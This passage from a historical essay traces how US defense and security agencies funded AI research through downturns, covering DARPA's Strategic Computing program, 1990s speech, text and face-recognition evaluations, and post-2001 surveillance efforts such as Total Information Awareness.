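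He also accepts that DARPA's most favored laboratories may have suffered. Their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so the field could easily remember their bad decade as a bad decade for AI as a whole. Most AI researchers had never had a large, informally awarded contract, so they had none to lose.

Seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977, and all eight of their authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford, as Haigh points out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides. ARPA had spent heavily on AI at both universities in the 1960s. That spending probably helped the field grow through the 1970s, when the agency had become more demanding. The people trained in those years may count as a cushion against the cutbacks, though an unplanned one.

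### Cause or cushion?

The military link to the cutbacks is clearest for translation, robotics and speech, which all had obvious security uses. Intelligence agencies read foreign documents, commanders give spoken orders, and SRI had described its robots as machines for hostile places. If security demand reliably protected the capabilities that security agencies wanted, these should have been among the safest subjects in AI. They lost their funding because sponsors judged that the research was progressing too slowly. To keep its funding, research needs sponsors who want the capability and also believe it will arrive reasonably soon.

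The sponsors had some grounds for doubt. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1960 that within 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organization. Researchers later learned from the new theory of computational complexity that many of their central problems were fundamentally hard mathematically, so a clever shortcut was unlikely. A disappointed civilian council in Britain treated Edinburgh much as the American military treated SRI. Technical disappointment therefore explains part of the cutbacks, which hurt so much because funding was concentrated.

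Military sponsors also cushioned the cutbacks somewhat. ARPA shielded all its projects from the strictest version of the Mansfield test and kept paying the leading laboratories while the armed services were canceling grants in physics and mathematics. John Foster, the director of defense research, gave Mansfield the Pentagon's rationale in December 1969, saying that if other sponsors neglected basic fields the military needed, including parts of computer science, his department had to make sure those fields did not lag. This came close to promising countercyclical funding, but only for fields with a potential military use.

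Congress wanted a civilian agency, NSF, to make up for military cutbacks, rather than the reverse. In *Public Law 91-441* it called for more government support for basic science, with a larger share coming from NSF. GAO noted that NSF's budget request for fiscal 1971 had already gone up so that the agency could take over good projects that the Pentagon and other agencies were dropping.

Total budgets can't account for what happened to particular lines of AI. Congress authorized about $7.2 billion for military research and development in fiscal 1970, under *Public Law 91-121*, and about $8.2 billion in fiscal 1974, under *Public Law 93-155*. That 13 percent increase was well below inflation, so the total shrank slowly in real terms. This decline doesn't explain why robotics lost money while BBN in 1978 was running a project on the meaning of a formal notation. Program managers chose what to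 fund, under pressure from Congress and from the panels that reviewed their work.

Military funding for AI in these years was closer to acyclical than to procyclical or countercyclical. The general research cut of fiscal 1970 overlapped with a recession, but that fiscal year began five months before the recession started in December 1969. Nothing ties the cuts in translation, robotics or speech to the state of the economy.

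## What happened to defense AI money when the expert-systems market collapsed?

AI had a sizable commercial market by the mid-1980s, so the 1987 slump is a better test of whether military funding offsets commercial downturns than anything in the 1970s. Defense funding held up for about a year, and federal spending on AI still rose in 1988. But by 1989 DARPA had cut its AI and robotics work by about a third from the 1987 level.

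### Strategic Computing

In the early 1980s Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, thought microchips, computer design and AI were all ready to advance quickly, and that progress in each would speed up the others. He wanted to fund all three and find uses for the results as they came. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, doubted that Congress would fund anything so open-ended. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history based partly on DARPA's own records, describes how Cooper insisted on naming the military systems the money would produce. Japan had also announced a large computing program aimed at AI, which helped the case for funding because it alarmed many members of Congress more than the Soviet Union did.

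DARPA's Strategic Computing program began in 1983. The agency planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years and spent almost exactly that. Unlike earlier large AI programs, it committed about 60 percent of the money to industry. The National Research Council notes that more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defense companies.

Each service was to get one application, and all three depended on expert systems. The Autonomous Land Vehicle would drive itself across country for the Army. The Pilot's Associate would assess threats, plan maneuvers and check for faults aboard an Air Force fighter. Battle management software would help Navy commanders keep track of their ships and plan operations.

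### Expert systems and Lisp machines

An expert system covers one narrow field and has two parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules collected from specialists, with the rules usually written as "if this is true, then conclude that." A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to a new case, often using one rule's conclusion as input to the next.

Collecting the rules was slow. MYCIN, a Stanford system for diagnosing blood infections, took 20 person-years to produce 475 of them. But the Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that a system for configuring its computers was saving it $40 million a year, and stories like this attracted customers and start-ups.

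DARPA wanted to make expert systems more general. It paid two young California companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop shells, which are expert systems without the subject knowledge. Users could then add rules for their own subjects. The program's planners hoped for systems that could run 30,000 rules, up from about 2,000 in existing ones.

Many AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language designed for manipulating symbols. Symbolics, Lisp Machine Inc. (LMI) and a few other companies sold computers built to run it, typically for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

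### Why the market fell

Lisp machines lost out to cheaper general-purpose workstations. By early 1986, workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems were powerful enough to run Lisp programs, and a Lisp machine cost three to four times as much even with DARPA's negotiated discount. LMI went bankrupt in 1987. Tech Monitor reported that Texas Instruments lost money on automation and AI that year, partly because a major customer, presumably LMI, had failed. Symbolics, the market leader, lost more than $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 fiscal year and filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

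This need not have hurt AI as a whole, because customers could move to Sun workstations and keep using expert systems. But many customers were also losing faith in the software. John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, argued that expert systems were "brittle" because a small advance in knowledge or change in practice could make one obsolete. Many companies also lacked the skills to maintain them, and investors became impatient with start-ups that were slow to deliver products. Expert systems survived in more modest roles, and a 1997 review put the North American market for them at roughly $250 million.

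### DARPA's part in the boom

The National Research Council describes the Lisp machine market as "clearly tied to" Strategic Computing, which also attracted much venture capital and corporate investment to AI. In March 1984 DARPA approved the purchase of 30 Symbolics Lisp machines for its researchers for about $2.8 million, and it later paid $1.1 million for 20 cheaper ones. In all, the program acquired 83 machines from Symbolics, ten from Texas Instruments, five from Xerox and one from LMI. DARPA also gave Texas Instruments $6 million to fit a Lisp processor onto a single chip, according to the Good Science Project, a science-policy nonprofit.

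These purchases were too small to have created the market. Even if the other 33 Symbolics machines each cost as much as those in the first batch, DARPA paid the company only about $7 million over several years. Symbolics sold nearly 15 times that amount in fiscal 1987 alone. DARPA's contractors may have bought more machines out of their own budgets, so the share of sales tied to DARPA was probably higher, but most of the demand seems to have come from other buyers.

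The boom had also started without the program. Digital received the first version of its expert system in 1980, and commercial successes like this helped persuade Kahn and his colleagues that AI was ready for military use. Security demand was therefore procyclical during the boom. DARPA probably inflated the market more by raising investors' hopes than by buying computers.

DARPA turned away from Lisp machines early. Its researchers were already choosing workstations instead by the beginning of 1986, and by June the agency had ordered 45 workstations from Sun. Budget cuts then reduced its equipment purchases in fiscal 1987 and 1988, when the Lisp machine companies most needed buyers. Purchases recovered in 1989, but by then DARPA mainly wanted parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors.

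Military money could also make it harder for a company to adapt. Teknowledge had written its shell in Lisp, but General Motors, one of its major investors, insisted on expert systems in C, a more widely used language. Roland and Shiman report that Teknowledge's second DARPA contract did not allow it to spend the money on converting the shell to C, so the company had to pay for the conversion another way.

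### Federal spending from 1984 to 1988

The National Research Council reproduces estimates of federal AI research funding that Goldstein published in 1992. The table below regroups them by sponsor, in millions of dollars.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, basic research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| DARPA, applied research | 56 | 78 | 138 | 135.5 | 151 |
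| Other defense agencies | 11 | 20.5 | 38.5 | 41 | 42 |
| Agencies outside the Pentagon | 17 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 45 |
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Strategic Computing (included above) | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |

Federal AI funding rose by $17 million, or 6.6 percent, between 1987 and 1988. Only half of this increase came from the Pentagon, whose AI funding grew by just under 4 percent, roughly the rate of inflation. Other agencies raised their AI funding by 23 percent.

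In 1988, DARPA cut its funding for basic AI research by $8 million and increased its funding for applied AI research by $15.5 million. Civilian agencies added $8.5 million to their own basic AI research that year, which kept the federal total for basic AI research almost unchanged.

Without Strategic Computing, federal AI funding would have fallen by $6 million in 1988. But the program paid for much more than AI. The amounts in the last row of the table are close to Roland and Shiman's figures for the program's entire budget, and for 1986 they are identical. Goldstein must therefore have counted most of the program as applied AI research, including its work on chips and parallel computers. In 1987 the program budgeted only $22.9 million for AI, not counting the military applications.

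The shift from basic to applied research also partly reflects how programs were labeled. DARPA budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied research, although universities and government laboratories had a large part in it. The National Research Council warns that such categories are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence.

### Jack Schwartz's cuts

Strategic Computing's budget had already been cut before the market fell, because a law passed in December 1985 forced across-the-board reductions in federal spending to bring down the deficit. Between January and July 1986, the budget of DARPA's computing offices fell by 31 percent, from $244.5 million to $169.4 million. Strategic Computing was left with $104 million that year and $102.3 million the next, although the original plan had called for $150 million a year. In 1988 its budget rose to $132 million, the highest it ever reached.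 The increase during the slump thus partly reversed an earlier political cut, and Roland and Shiman do not describe it as an attempt to help struggling AI companies.

Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took charge of DARPA's computing office in the fall of 1987. He thought AI needed new ideas and that a crash program could not produce them. He wanted DARPA to act like a surfer, waiting for a technology that was already gaining momentum and then spending its limited money on it. He believed parallel computing was such a technology and AI was not.

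The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Funding for basic AI research fell by $13 million in one year, to $21.8 million. Spending on expert systems rose to $5.2 million by 1988, then fell to $3 million by 1990.

These cuts don't contradict the rising totals in the table, mainly because of their timing. Fiscal 1988 began in October 1987, around the time Schwartz arrived, so most of that year's budget reflected earlier decisions. If basic AI research lost $13 million and ended at $21.8 million, it started at about $35 million, close to the $36 million Goldstein gives for DARPA's basic research in 1988. The cut therefore probably fell in 1989, the first year missing from the table.

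The two sets of figures also measure different things. The $47 million for AI and robotics in 1987 was about a quarter of what Goldstein counted as DARPA's AI research that year. A deep cut to this smaller budget could easily go unnoticed in a total that included parallel computers.

Schwartz cut some programs but gave more money to speech recognition and Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van, and he started programs in machine learning and neural modeling. He also let Teknowledge and IntelliCorp keep their existing contracts, but warned them not to expect new ones and wanted their results by the end of fiscal 1990. The companies therefore had some military income for two or three years after the market turned. Roland and Shiman believe that Teknowledge's experience with DARPA work helped it survive while other AI firms were failing, but both companies credited their own commercial sense.

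### What happened to the three military systems

The three systems that DARPA had promised Congress met different fates, though all of them should have been safe if defense money was moving toward applications. What happened to each system depended a good deal on whether a military service wanted it.

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was the first project DARPA cut. Martin Marietta began work on it in 1984 with $10.6 million for 42 months, according to *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020). In August 1987 the vehicle crossed open country, using its own sensors to find a way around obstacles. That November it reached 20 kilometers an hour on a road and steered around trash cans. A panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the next day, and on its advice the agency ended development and kept the vehicle only as a test bed. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988.

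DARPA gave up its Autonomous Land Vehicle while the vehicle was still improving. The test bed would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, few researchers wanted to use it, and the Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle. One officer complained that the vehicle would be too easy a target because it was huge, slow and painted white. Carnegie Mellon continued to work on self-driving, and DARPA took up the problem again in the 2000s by holding races for driverless vehicles.

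The Pilot's Associate had a more interested customer. An Air Force laboratory supervised the work closely, and Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft each paid half the cost of their own versions, hoping for an advantage in bidding for the next fighter. In a simulator in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and drew up a new plan when the mission changed. According to the Good Science Project, the software needed three hours of computing for half an hour of flight.

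DARPA then ordered the pilot's associate team to stop experimenting and produce something that would work in an existing aircraft with available computers. The agency was under political pressure to show results, and a presidential commission had recommended in 1986 that it build more prototypes for the armed services. The engineers chose conservative technology to meet the new demands, but they did not produce a usable system, and no pilot's associate had entered service by the end of the 1990s. Brachman and colleagues suggest that the lack of a big success may have started a milder AI winter, in which DARPA kept funding research but turned from ambitious complete systems to individual technologies.

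Battle management did best. In 1986 the Navy began running the software at its Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours, and officers were using it routinely to monitor which ships were ready for duty. It was an expert system, the kind of product that had disappointed many companies, but the Navy had worked with DARPA from the start to fit it to a job that needed doing. The fleet therefore had little reason to stop using it when commercial vendors failed.

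### After 1988

Goldstein's estimates end too soon to show whether total federal AI funding fell in 1989, or whether civilian agencies kept replacing DARPA's basic research money. They also leave out AI that the services bought as finished products. Other figures supply only some of the missing information. Total funding for Strategic Computing had fallen below $100 million by 1990. DARPA restored much of the planned funding for basic AI research in 1991, but over the next five years its information sciences budget, which included such research, fell from $35 million to $22 million.

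The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program, partly made up for Strategic Computing's losses. It contributed $15.2 million to DARPA's work on computer architectures in fiscal 1987 and a total of $209.2 million by 1992. The money helped the parts of Strategic Computing that Schwartz already favored, but did much less for expert systems.

*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, treats the end of Strategic Computing as a partial cause of the AI winter. This is plausible for research laboratories, which Schwartz's cuts affected directly. It is less plausible for the Lisp machine makers, because LMI had failed and Symbolics was losing money before the cuts took effect.

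Defense funding therefore fell too, but later than the expert-systems market. At the 1984 panel, Ron Ohlander had predicted that government funding would hold up, and he was right for 1988. Roger Schank's prediction that it would follow business funding down was closer for the years after that.

In Roland and Shiman's account, Schwartz did not need the complaints from company presidents that Schank had feared to make him doubt expert systems. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, he had argued that they succeeded through clever programming for particular tasks, not general principles that would carry over to other tasks. Disappointed customers were learning much the same thing from experience. Military funding offers little protection against this kind of slump, because the technical failures that drive away private buyers also give the military a reason to stop funding the work.

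## Which AI capabilities did security agencies keep funding in the 1990s?

American security agencies kept paying for software that transcribes speech, searches text and extracts facts from it, recognizes faces, identifies vehicles in radar images and plans military transport. Most of these capabilities help with surveillance or targeting, which supports the claim that security funding favors particular capabilities. The evidence that these capabilities would have stalled without that funding is much weaker, because companies were advancing several of them for their own reasons.

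*Between the Booms* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes how investors stopped funding AI startups, research grants became harder to get, and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Defense budgets also shrank after the Cold War, so security agencies had to choose which programs to keep. The programs below are some of the main ones they funded.

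| Program | Main sponsors | Years | What the software had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech evaluations | DARPA | From the mid-1980s | Transcribe and interpret speech |
| Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) | DARPA and the Navy | 1987–1998 | Extract facts from reports |
| TIPSTER | DARPA and the CIA | 1991–1998 | Extract facts from text and search it |
| Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and DARPA | From 1992 | Search large collections of documents |
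| Face Recognition Technology (FERET) | Pentagon counterdrug program | 1993–1997 | Match photographs of faces |
| Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) | DARPA and the Air Force | Mid-1990s | Identify military vehicles in radar images |
| Planning Initiative, including DART | DARPA and the Air Force | 1989–1998 | Plan and schedule military operations |

### Speech recognition

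When DARPA returned to speech in the mid-1980s, its program manager Charles Wayne offered researchers money on condition that they submit to regular tests. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Wayne with ending a funding winter in speech and language research, and blames that winter on John Pierce, the Bell Laboratories manager who had opposed DARPA's first speech program. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, argue that nobody in America could have funded any other sort of program at the time. Church helped lead the field's turn to measurement, so he knows this history well but isn't neutral.

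Before each test, the groups trained their software on the same recordings and transcripts. NIST then gave them new recordings and calculated each system's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. If a system gets eight words wrong in a 100-word passage, misses three and adds two, its word error rate is 13 percent.

DARPA made its speech tasks harder as the systems improved. Around 1990, people read commands aloud to the software or asked it questions about air travel in their own words. In tests from the winter of 1992 to 1993 that Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues documented, the air travel vocabulary was typically under 2,000 words, while new tests based on the Wall Street Journal used 5,000 to more than 20,000. DARPA then moved on to broadcast news. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus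 and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest word error rate fell from 16.2 percent to 13.5 percent in a year. The recordings changed from year to year, so some of that improvement may reflect easier material.

Air travel and business news were civilian subjects, but DARPA had military uses in mind. Wayne wrote in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) that the aim was to develop components that the Department of Defense could quickly adapt to many applications. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* lists two further test series, both dating from 1996, on identifying the speaker and the language spoken. An intelligence agency could use both capabilities to sort intercepted calls.

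Some of this money helped Dragon Systems develop a commercial product. According to the National Research Council, Dragon won the first of a series of DARPA contracts in 1986, four years after its founding, to work on recognizing continuous speech from any speaker. By 1990 it could demonstrate continuous speech recognition with a 5,000-word vocabulary on a personal computer. It won a DARPA contract for machine-assisted translation in 1991, and in 1993 a federal award to work with Analog Devices on speech recognition for desktop and handheld computers.

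Dragon also supported itself with custom projects and with simpler products that required users to pause between words. It sold 25 percent of its stock to the disk-drive maker Seagate to pay for the expansion that supported its 1997 dictation program. IBM rushed to develop a rival program and released it a month after Dragon's, so consumers would probably have had dictation software within a few years even if Dragon had failed. But IBM had also taken part in DARPA's speech programs, so its product doesn't show what would have happened without those programs.

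The brokerage Charles Schwab soon adopted DARPA technology for a telephone service that could recognize the names of 13,000 securities. DARPA also supplied devices for Bosnia that translated spoken English phrases into Serbo-Croatian or Russian.

### Extracting and searching text

In the Message Understanding Conferences, software read a report and filled in a database form. Given an article about a bombing, for example, it had to find the date, place, attackers, target and weapon. The texts reflected what the sponsors needed to read. MUC-2, in 1989, used Navy operational messages. MUC-3, in 1991, used news reports about terrorism in Latin America from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the American government.

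By the mid-1990s the best systems could pick out the names of people, places and organizations almost as well as human readers. They were much worse at assembling a complete account of an event, and their scores on that task generally stayed between 50 and 65 on a 100-point scale until the conferences ended in 1998. The tests changed subject several times, so scores from different years are hard to compare, but there was no breakthrough. Finding names later became a standard component of civilian software for searching and analyzing documents.

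TIPSTER paid for both extraction and search, and TREC began as part of it. Participants searched the same large collection of documents and ranked their results by relevance. As Church and Hestness explain, judges then examined only documents that at least one system had returned. This made large tests practical, although a relevant document that every system missed could go uncounted. The best systems became roughly twice as effective over TREC's first six years.

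The obvious civilian use of information retrieval is in search engines. Researchers had been running shared tests since the 1960s, so DARPA did not introduce measurement to the field. TREC mainly gave them much larger collections and a regular schedule, and NIST continued the conference after TIPSTER ended.

### Faces and radar images

Before FERET, most face recognition researchers tested their software on their own small image collections, so nobody could tell whose method worked best. The program cost a little over $6.5 million and assembled 14,126 images of 1,199 people. When set to accept only one impostor in 1,000, the best systems rejected the right person 79 percent of the time in 1993 and 54 percent of the time in 1997.

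This was progress, but the software still turned away more than half of the people it should have admitted, so a guard could not have relied on it. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) argues that over several decades, before deep learning, shared challenges repeatedly raised performance on faces, fingerprints, irises, voices and text from poor to human level. Much of the improvement on faces came after FERET. Several university groups in the tests had links to companies that sold face recognition, and from 2000 a successor series evaluated commercial products. The larger security market for these products came after 2001.

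The MSTAR program worked on automatic target recognition using synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into a detailed image, even at night or through cloud. In 1995 and 1996 the program collected images of tanks, personnel carriers and other vehicles from many angles, and it later released images of ten vehicle types to the public.

Researchers' software soon identified more than 90 percent of the public images correctly when it was trained and tested under similar conditions. Accuracy fell when the radar's angle changed or a vehicle carried different equipment, as could happen in a war. Radar images have civilian uses, such as mapping floods, but few private customers need to distinguish between types of tanks. MSTAR is therefore the best example from this period of security agencies funding a capability that the market would have neglected.

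### Planning for the Gulf War

Unlike the speech and face programs, the Planning Initiative built software with military users and judged much of it by whether those users adopted it. Its first major product, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), helped the United States move forces to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991. Human planners wrote the transport plans, and DART combined databases with rules from experts to check whether the plans were feasible.

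*Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* reports that DART reduced this check from four days to hours. It also describes DART as the military's first major operational deployment of AI, although the Navy had been running DARPA's battle management software at Pearl Harbor since 1986.

*Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) puts the initiative's research budget at about $66 million over its three phases. It also repeats a Commerce Department claim that DART's use in the Gulf repaid 30 years of American government spending on AI. This is hard to believe, because Goldstein estimates that federal AI research cost about $610 million between 1984 and 1988 alone, even without Strategic Computing. DART would have had to save more than that within months. Tate gives no calculation to support the claim, and faster checking of transport plans isn't enough to establish it.

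Later planning tools had mixed success. The Air Force used one to schedule transport aircraft and crews, but a 1996 program for planning air campaigns mostly failed to reach users because replacing parts of existing systems would have cost too much. For spacecraft and rovers, NASA adopted planners that break a large task into smaller ones until each is simple enough to carry out. Participants in the initiative also worked on responses to fires and oil spills.

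### How a shared test steers research

A sponsor steers a field mainly by choosing the task. Once it has paid for the data and scoring, any laboratory can compete, even one it does not fund. AT&T joined DARPA's speech tests voluntarily, and Wayne noted that many other outside groups took part in the text conferences. A sponsor's share of spending can understate its influence, because other organizations may spend their own money on the task it chose.

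Frequent scores also change how researchers work. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports Church's point that DARPA's efficient evaluations made "hill climbing" possible. A researcher could make a small change, measure the result, keep the change if it helped, and try another without waiting for an occasional formal evaluation.

The tests also favored programs that learn from examples, because they supplied the many recordings with correct transcripts that such programs need. Linguists who write rules by hand gain less from this data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA had the authority and resources to make shared tests the norm, and that this helped move AI from hand-written rules toward machine learning. DARPA also used shared tests in rule-based AI. A program it started in 1997 on large knowledge bases had its teams work on common problems, such as managing an international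 crisis, and evaluated them every year.

Some speech researchers thought the tests were suppressing new ideas. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that when a field has tuned its leading method for years, almost any sufficiently new approach will do worse at first. He gave examples of work that eventually improved speech recognition after raising error rates, in one case to 130 percent. (A rate can exceed 100 percent because added words count as errors.)

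In *Show What You Know*, Hermansky and Morgan (2003) compare the problem to looking for the lowest point in a landscape by only walking downhill. The walker will stop at the bottom of the nearest valley, even if there is a deeper one beyond the next ridge. Similarly, a field that publishes only reductions in error may never reach a better method.

The argument is sound in principle, but it doesn't establish how much DARPA's tests harmed the field. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers about the field's history. Some regretted that ideas that scored badly at first could not get funding, and blamed this for the retreat from neural networks until 2011. Many others welcomed the tests because they brought people together and exposed elegant methods that did not work. One participant associated DARPA's strictest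 demands for annual metrics with Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, so the strongest pressure may have come after the 1990s.

Shared tests also helped neural networks return. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet easily beat its rivals in an image recognition contest, and researchers and investors rushed to the approach. A method that scores badly at first can lose support, but researchers can use the same test to convince skeptics quickly once the method works. Research can then narrow again around the successful method. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks helped deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, crowd out several rival methods after about 2014.

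Jack Godfrey observed that systems did much better on standard tests than on the real tasks their sponsors cared about, a problem Church and Hestness call "Godfrey's Gap". A decade of falling error rates could therefore overstate how much more useful the systems had become to security agencies.

### What shrank

DARPA's information sciences budget fell 37 percent between 1991 and 1996, or about 45 percent after inflation. The National Research Council lists knowledge representation, reasoning and machine learning among the subjects this budget supported. Funding had just recovered in 1991, so the decline is measured from a fairly good year.

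Applied work had more money. DARPA's Intelligent Systems and Software program received roughly $60 million in 1995 to help military staff make decisions under time pressure. A separate program aimed to give commanders a better picture of the battlefield by combining data from many sources, and to retrieve information from large databases 100 times faster.

It is unclear whether applied AI grew enough to make up for the loss, because the $60 million is for a single year and also paid for software development and manufacturing automation. The shrinking basic budget also supported some speech and language research, so even the capabilities that security agencies favored may have lost part of their long-term funding. In the 1990s, the agencies protected work with a visible use better than they protected AI research in general.

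### Advances outside security funding

IBM developed much of the statistical approach to speech recognition that DARPA later promoted. In the 1970s IBM was losing business to makers of smaller computers and hoped speech recognition would give customers a reason to buy large ones. Fred Jelinek's group trained its software on whatever text it could find, including 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984, when DARPA was just returning to speech research, IBM had a reliable system with a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence. IBM extended the method to translation in the late 1980s.

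DARPA spread such methods and paid for shared data. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data for the adoption of common tests in speech and translation. The groups DARPA was funding in 1991 included the University of Pennsylvania, where Mitch Marcus led the creation of a huge collection of text for training language software. Without DARPA, statistical speech recognition would probably still have advanced at IBM, but fewer laboratories might have been able to work on it.

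Security agencies contributed less to neural networks in this period, despite the networks' military origins and a small DARPA program that Jack Schwartz had started. The first prominent success of neural networks was Bell Laboratories' software for reading handwritten digits. The U.S. Postal Service, a civilian agency that wanted to automate ZIP code reading, supplied training data. In 1996 the technology went into commercial bank check readers.

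Microsoft's Lumiere project, which began in 1993, drew on earlier research for NASA on displays for pilots and flight engineers. Lumiere used probabilities to guess when someone needed help with a program, and it became the basis of the assistant in Office 97. The number of AI-related patents issued each year in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, according to the National Research Council. Private firms held the vast majority of them. Changes in patent rules explain some of the increase, but companies were still investing in AI techniques after the term "AI" had gone out of fashion.

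Military involvement also helped drive away Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks. He left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto partly because he opposed American computer scientists' work on Reagan's missile defense program, according to Communications of the ACM. Canada then became the center of research on deep learning, the approach behind the next AI boom.

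## What did security buyers do in the technology slumps of 2000 to 2003 and 2022 to 2023?

In both slumps, money for surveillance and military autonomy held up better than money for technology in general. But the first slump coincided with the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the second with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and these security shocks explain most of what the buyers did. The slumps seem to have mattered more to the sellers, who had new reasons to look for military and police customers.

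The dot-com crash is easier to interpret than the 2022 slump because it began well before the September 11 attacks. American technology stocks peaked in March 2000, so companies were losing investors and customers for eighteen months before the United States began its war on terrorism. If security buyers were responding to the slump itself, they should have stepped in during those months. The 2022 slump had no comparable period because Russia invaded Ukraine just as venture investment was starting to fall.

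### Biometrics companies

In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, an American counterterrorism office drew up a list of technologies it wanted within 12 to 18 months. According to the Israeli business newspaper Globes, the list included biometrics (face recognition and automated speaker recognition) and systems for combining information. Security agencies had paid for research on all of these in the 1990s, so the attacks made existing priorities more urgent.

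Investors reacted faster than buyers. In *Experts*, ISRAEL21c, an outlet that promotes Israeli technology, cites an estimate by the bank Lehman Brothers that homeland security companies had doubled in value since the day before the September 11 attacks, while other sectors declined. But *Homeland Security A Boon for Tech?* (Woods, 2002) reports that at an investment symposium in Washington in March 2002, a senior White House official was asking for private help with security while some technology companies doubted that government work made business sense.

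Face recognition products were also not ready. The technology had been unreliable in the FERET tests of 1997. Police in Tampa, Florida, began scanning faces in an entertainment district in the summer of 2001, before the September 11 attacks, and gave up two years later without making any arrests from the scans. The attacks immediately raised the share prices of Visionics and Viisage, two of the best-known American face recognition companies, but both ended up in mergers.

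### In-Q-Tel and Palantir

The CIA set up its venture fund, In-Q-Tel, in 1999, near the top of the boom, so neither the slump nor the September 11 attacks can explain its creation. The agency was responding to commercial software that was improving faster than its own, and many young companies had little interest in selling to it. In-Q-Tel takes small stakes in such companies and pays them to adapt their products for intelligence agencies.

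The fund could nevertheless help a company through the slump until a much larger civilian buyer took over. In 2003 it invested in Keyhole, a small company whose software let users fly over a three-dimensional map built from satellite and aerial images. American forces soon used the software in Iraq. Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and turned the product into Google Earth.

Palantir, which makes software that finds connections in large collections of records, owes more to the attacks. Peter Thiel and his cofounders started the company in 2003 to apply ideas from fraud detection at PayPal, the online payments company, to counterterrorism. Established venture firms turned it down. In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million, but Thiel and his fund put in far more. The CIA's most valuable contribution was probably access to its analysts, who tried early versions of the software and told the engineers what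 was wrong with them.

The slump may have made it easier for Palantir to hire engineers and harder for it to find investors, but Thiel had money from the 2002 sale of PayPal. Without his money, In-Q-Tel's $2 million would not have kept the company going for long. Security demand therefore shaped Palantir's product, while private investors carried most of the risk.

### Total Information Awareness

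The Pentagon's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) dates the start of a controversial DARPA surveillance project to the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. DARPA originally called the project Total Information Awareness (TIA) and planned to use it to search credit card, medical, travel and police records for signs of terrorist activity. John Poindexter, a retired admiral, ran the office in charge of it.

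According to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, DARPA devoted $10 million in fiscal 2003 to assembling a prototype of the Total Information Awareness system and $137.5 million to research that could supply its parts. That research included speech, translation and recognizing people at a distance, and much of it continued work DARPA had funded in the 1990s, before the program existed. It received $317.0 million in fiscal 2001 through 2003, and fiscal 2001 ended less than three weeks after the September 11 attacks. For fiscal 2004 the Pentagon requested $169.2 million for this research, 23 percent more than in fiscal 2003.

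Congress never approved that plan. In early 2003 it demanded a detailed report on the program. Changing "Total" to "Terrorism" in the program's name did not calm the critics, and that September, House and Senate negotiators agreed to end its funding and abolish Poindexter's office. Critics objected to the government searching innocent people's records, and their objection had nothing to do with the economy.

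The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, forbids spending on the program under "this or any other Act" but exempts counterterrorism and foreign intelligence tools described in a classified annex. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* noted at the time that some of the work could continue in other offices.

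Sniffen (2004), reporting for the Associated Press, found that some Total Information Awareness (TIA) projects had moved to intelligence offices. Congress had also left alone a similar $64 million program at the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a little-known office that employed some of the same researchers. *TIA Lives On*, a later investigation of the transfers, traced two of the most important components to ARDA, which was based at the headquarters of the National Security Agency. One was the prototype that tied the other tools together, which the consulting firm Hicks & Associates had been building under a $19 million contract. The intelligence agencies may have dropped or reduced the prototype's privacy-protection technology after the move.

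Part of the Total Information Awareness (TIA) program survived a vote in Congress to stop it, which supports the claim that demand for surveillance persists. Budget data can mislead here, because DARPA's public accounts show a large surveillance program ending in late 2003, when some of the work had only moved to a secret budget. How much money moved with it is unknown, so total spending could still have fallen.

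### Driverless races and a personal assistant

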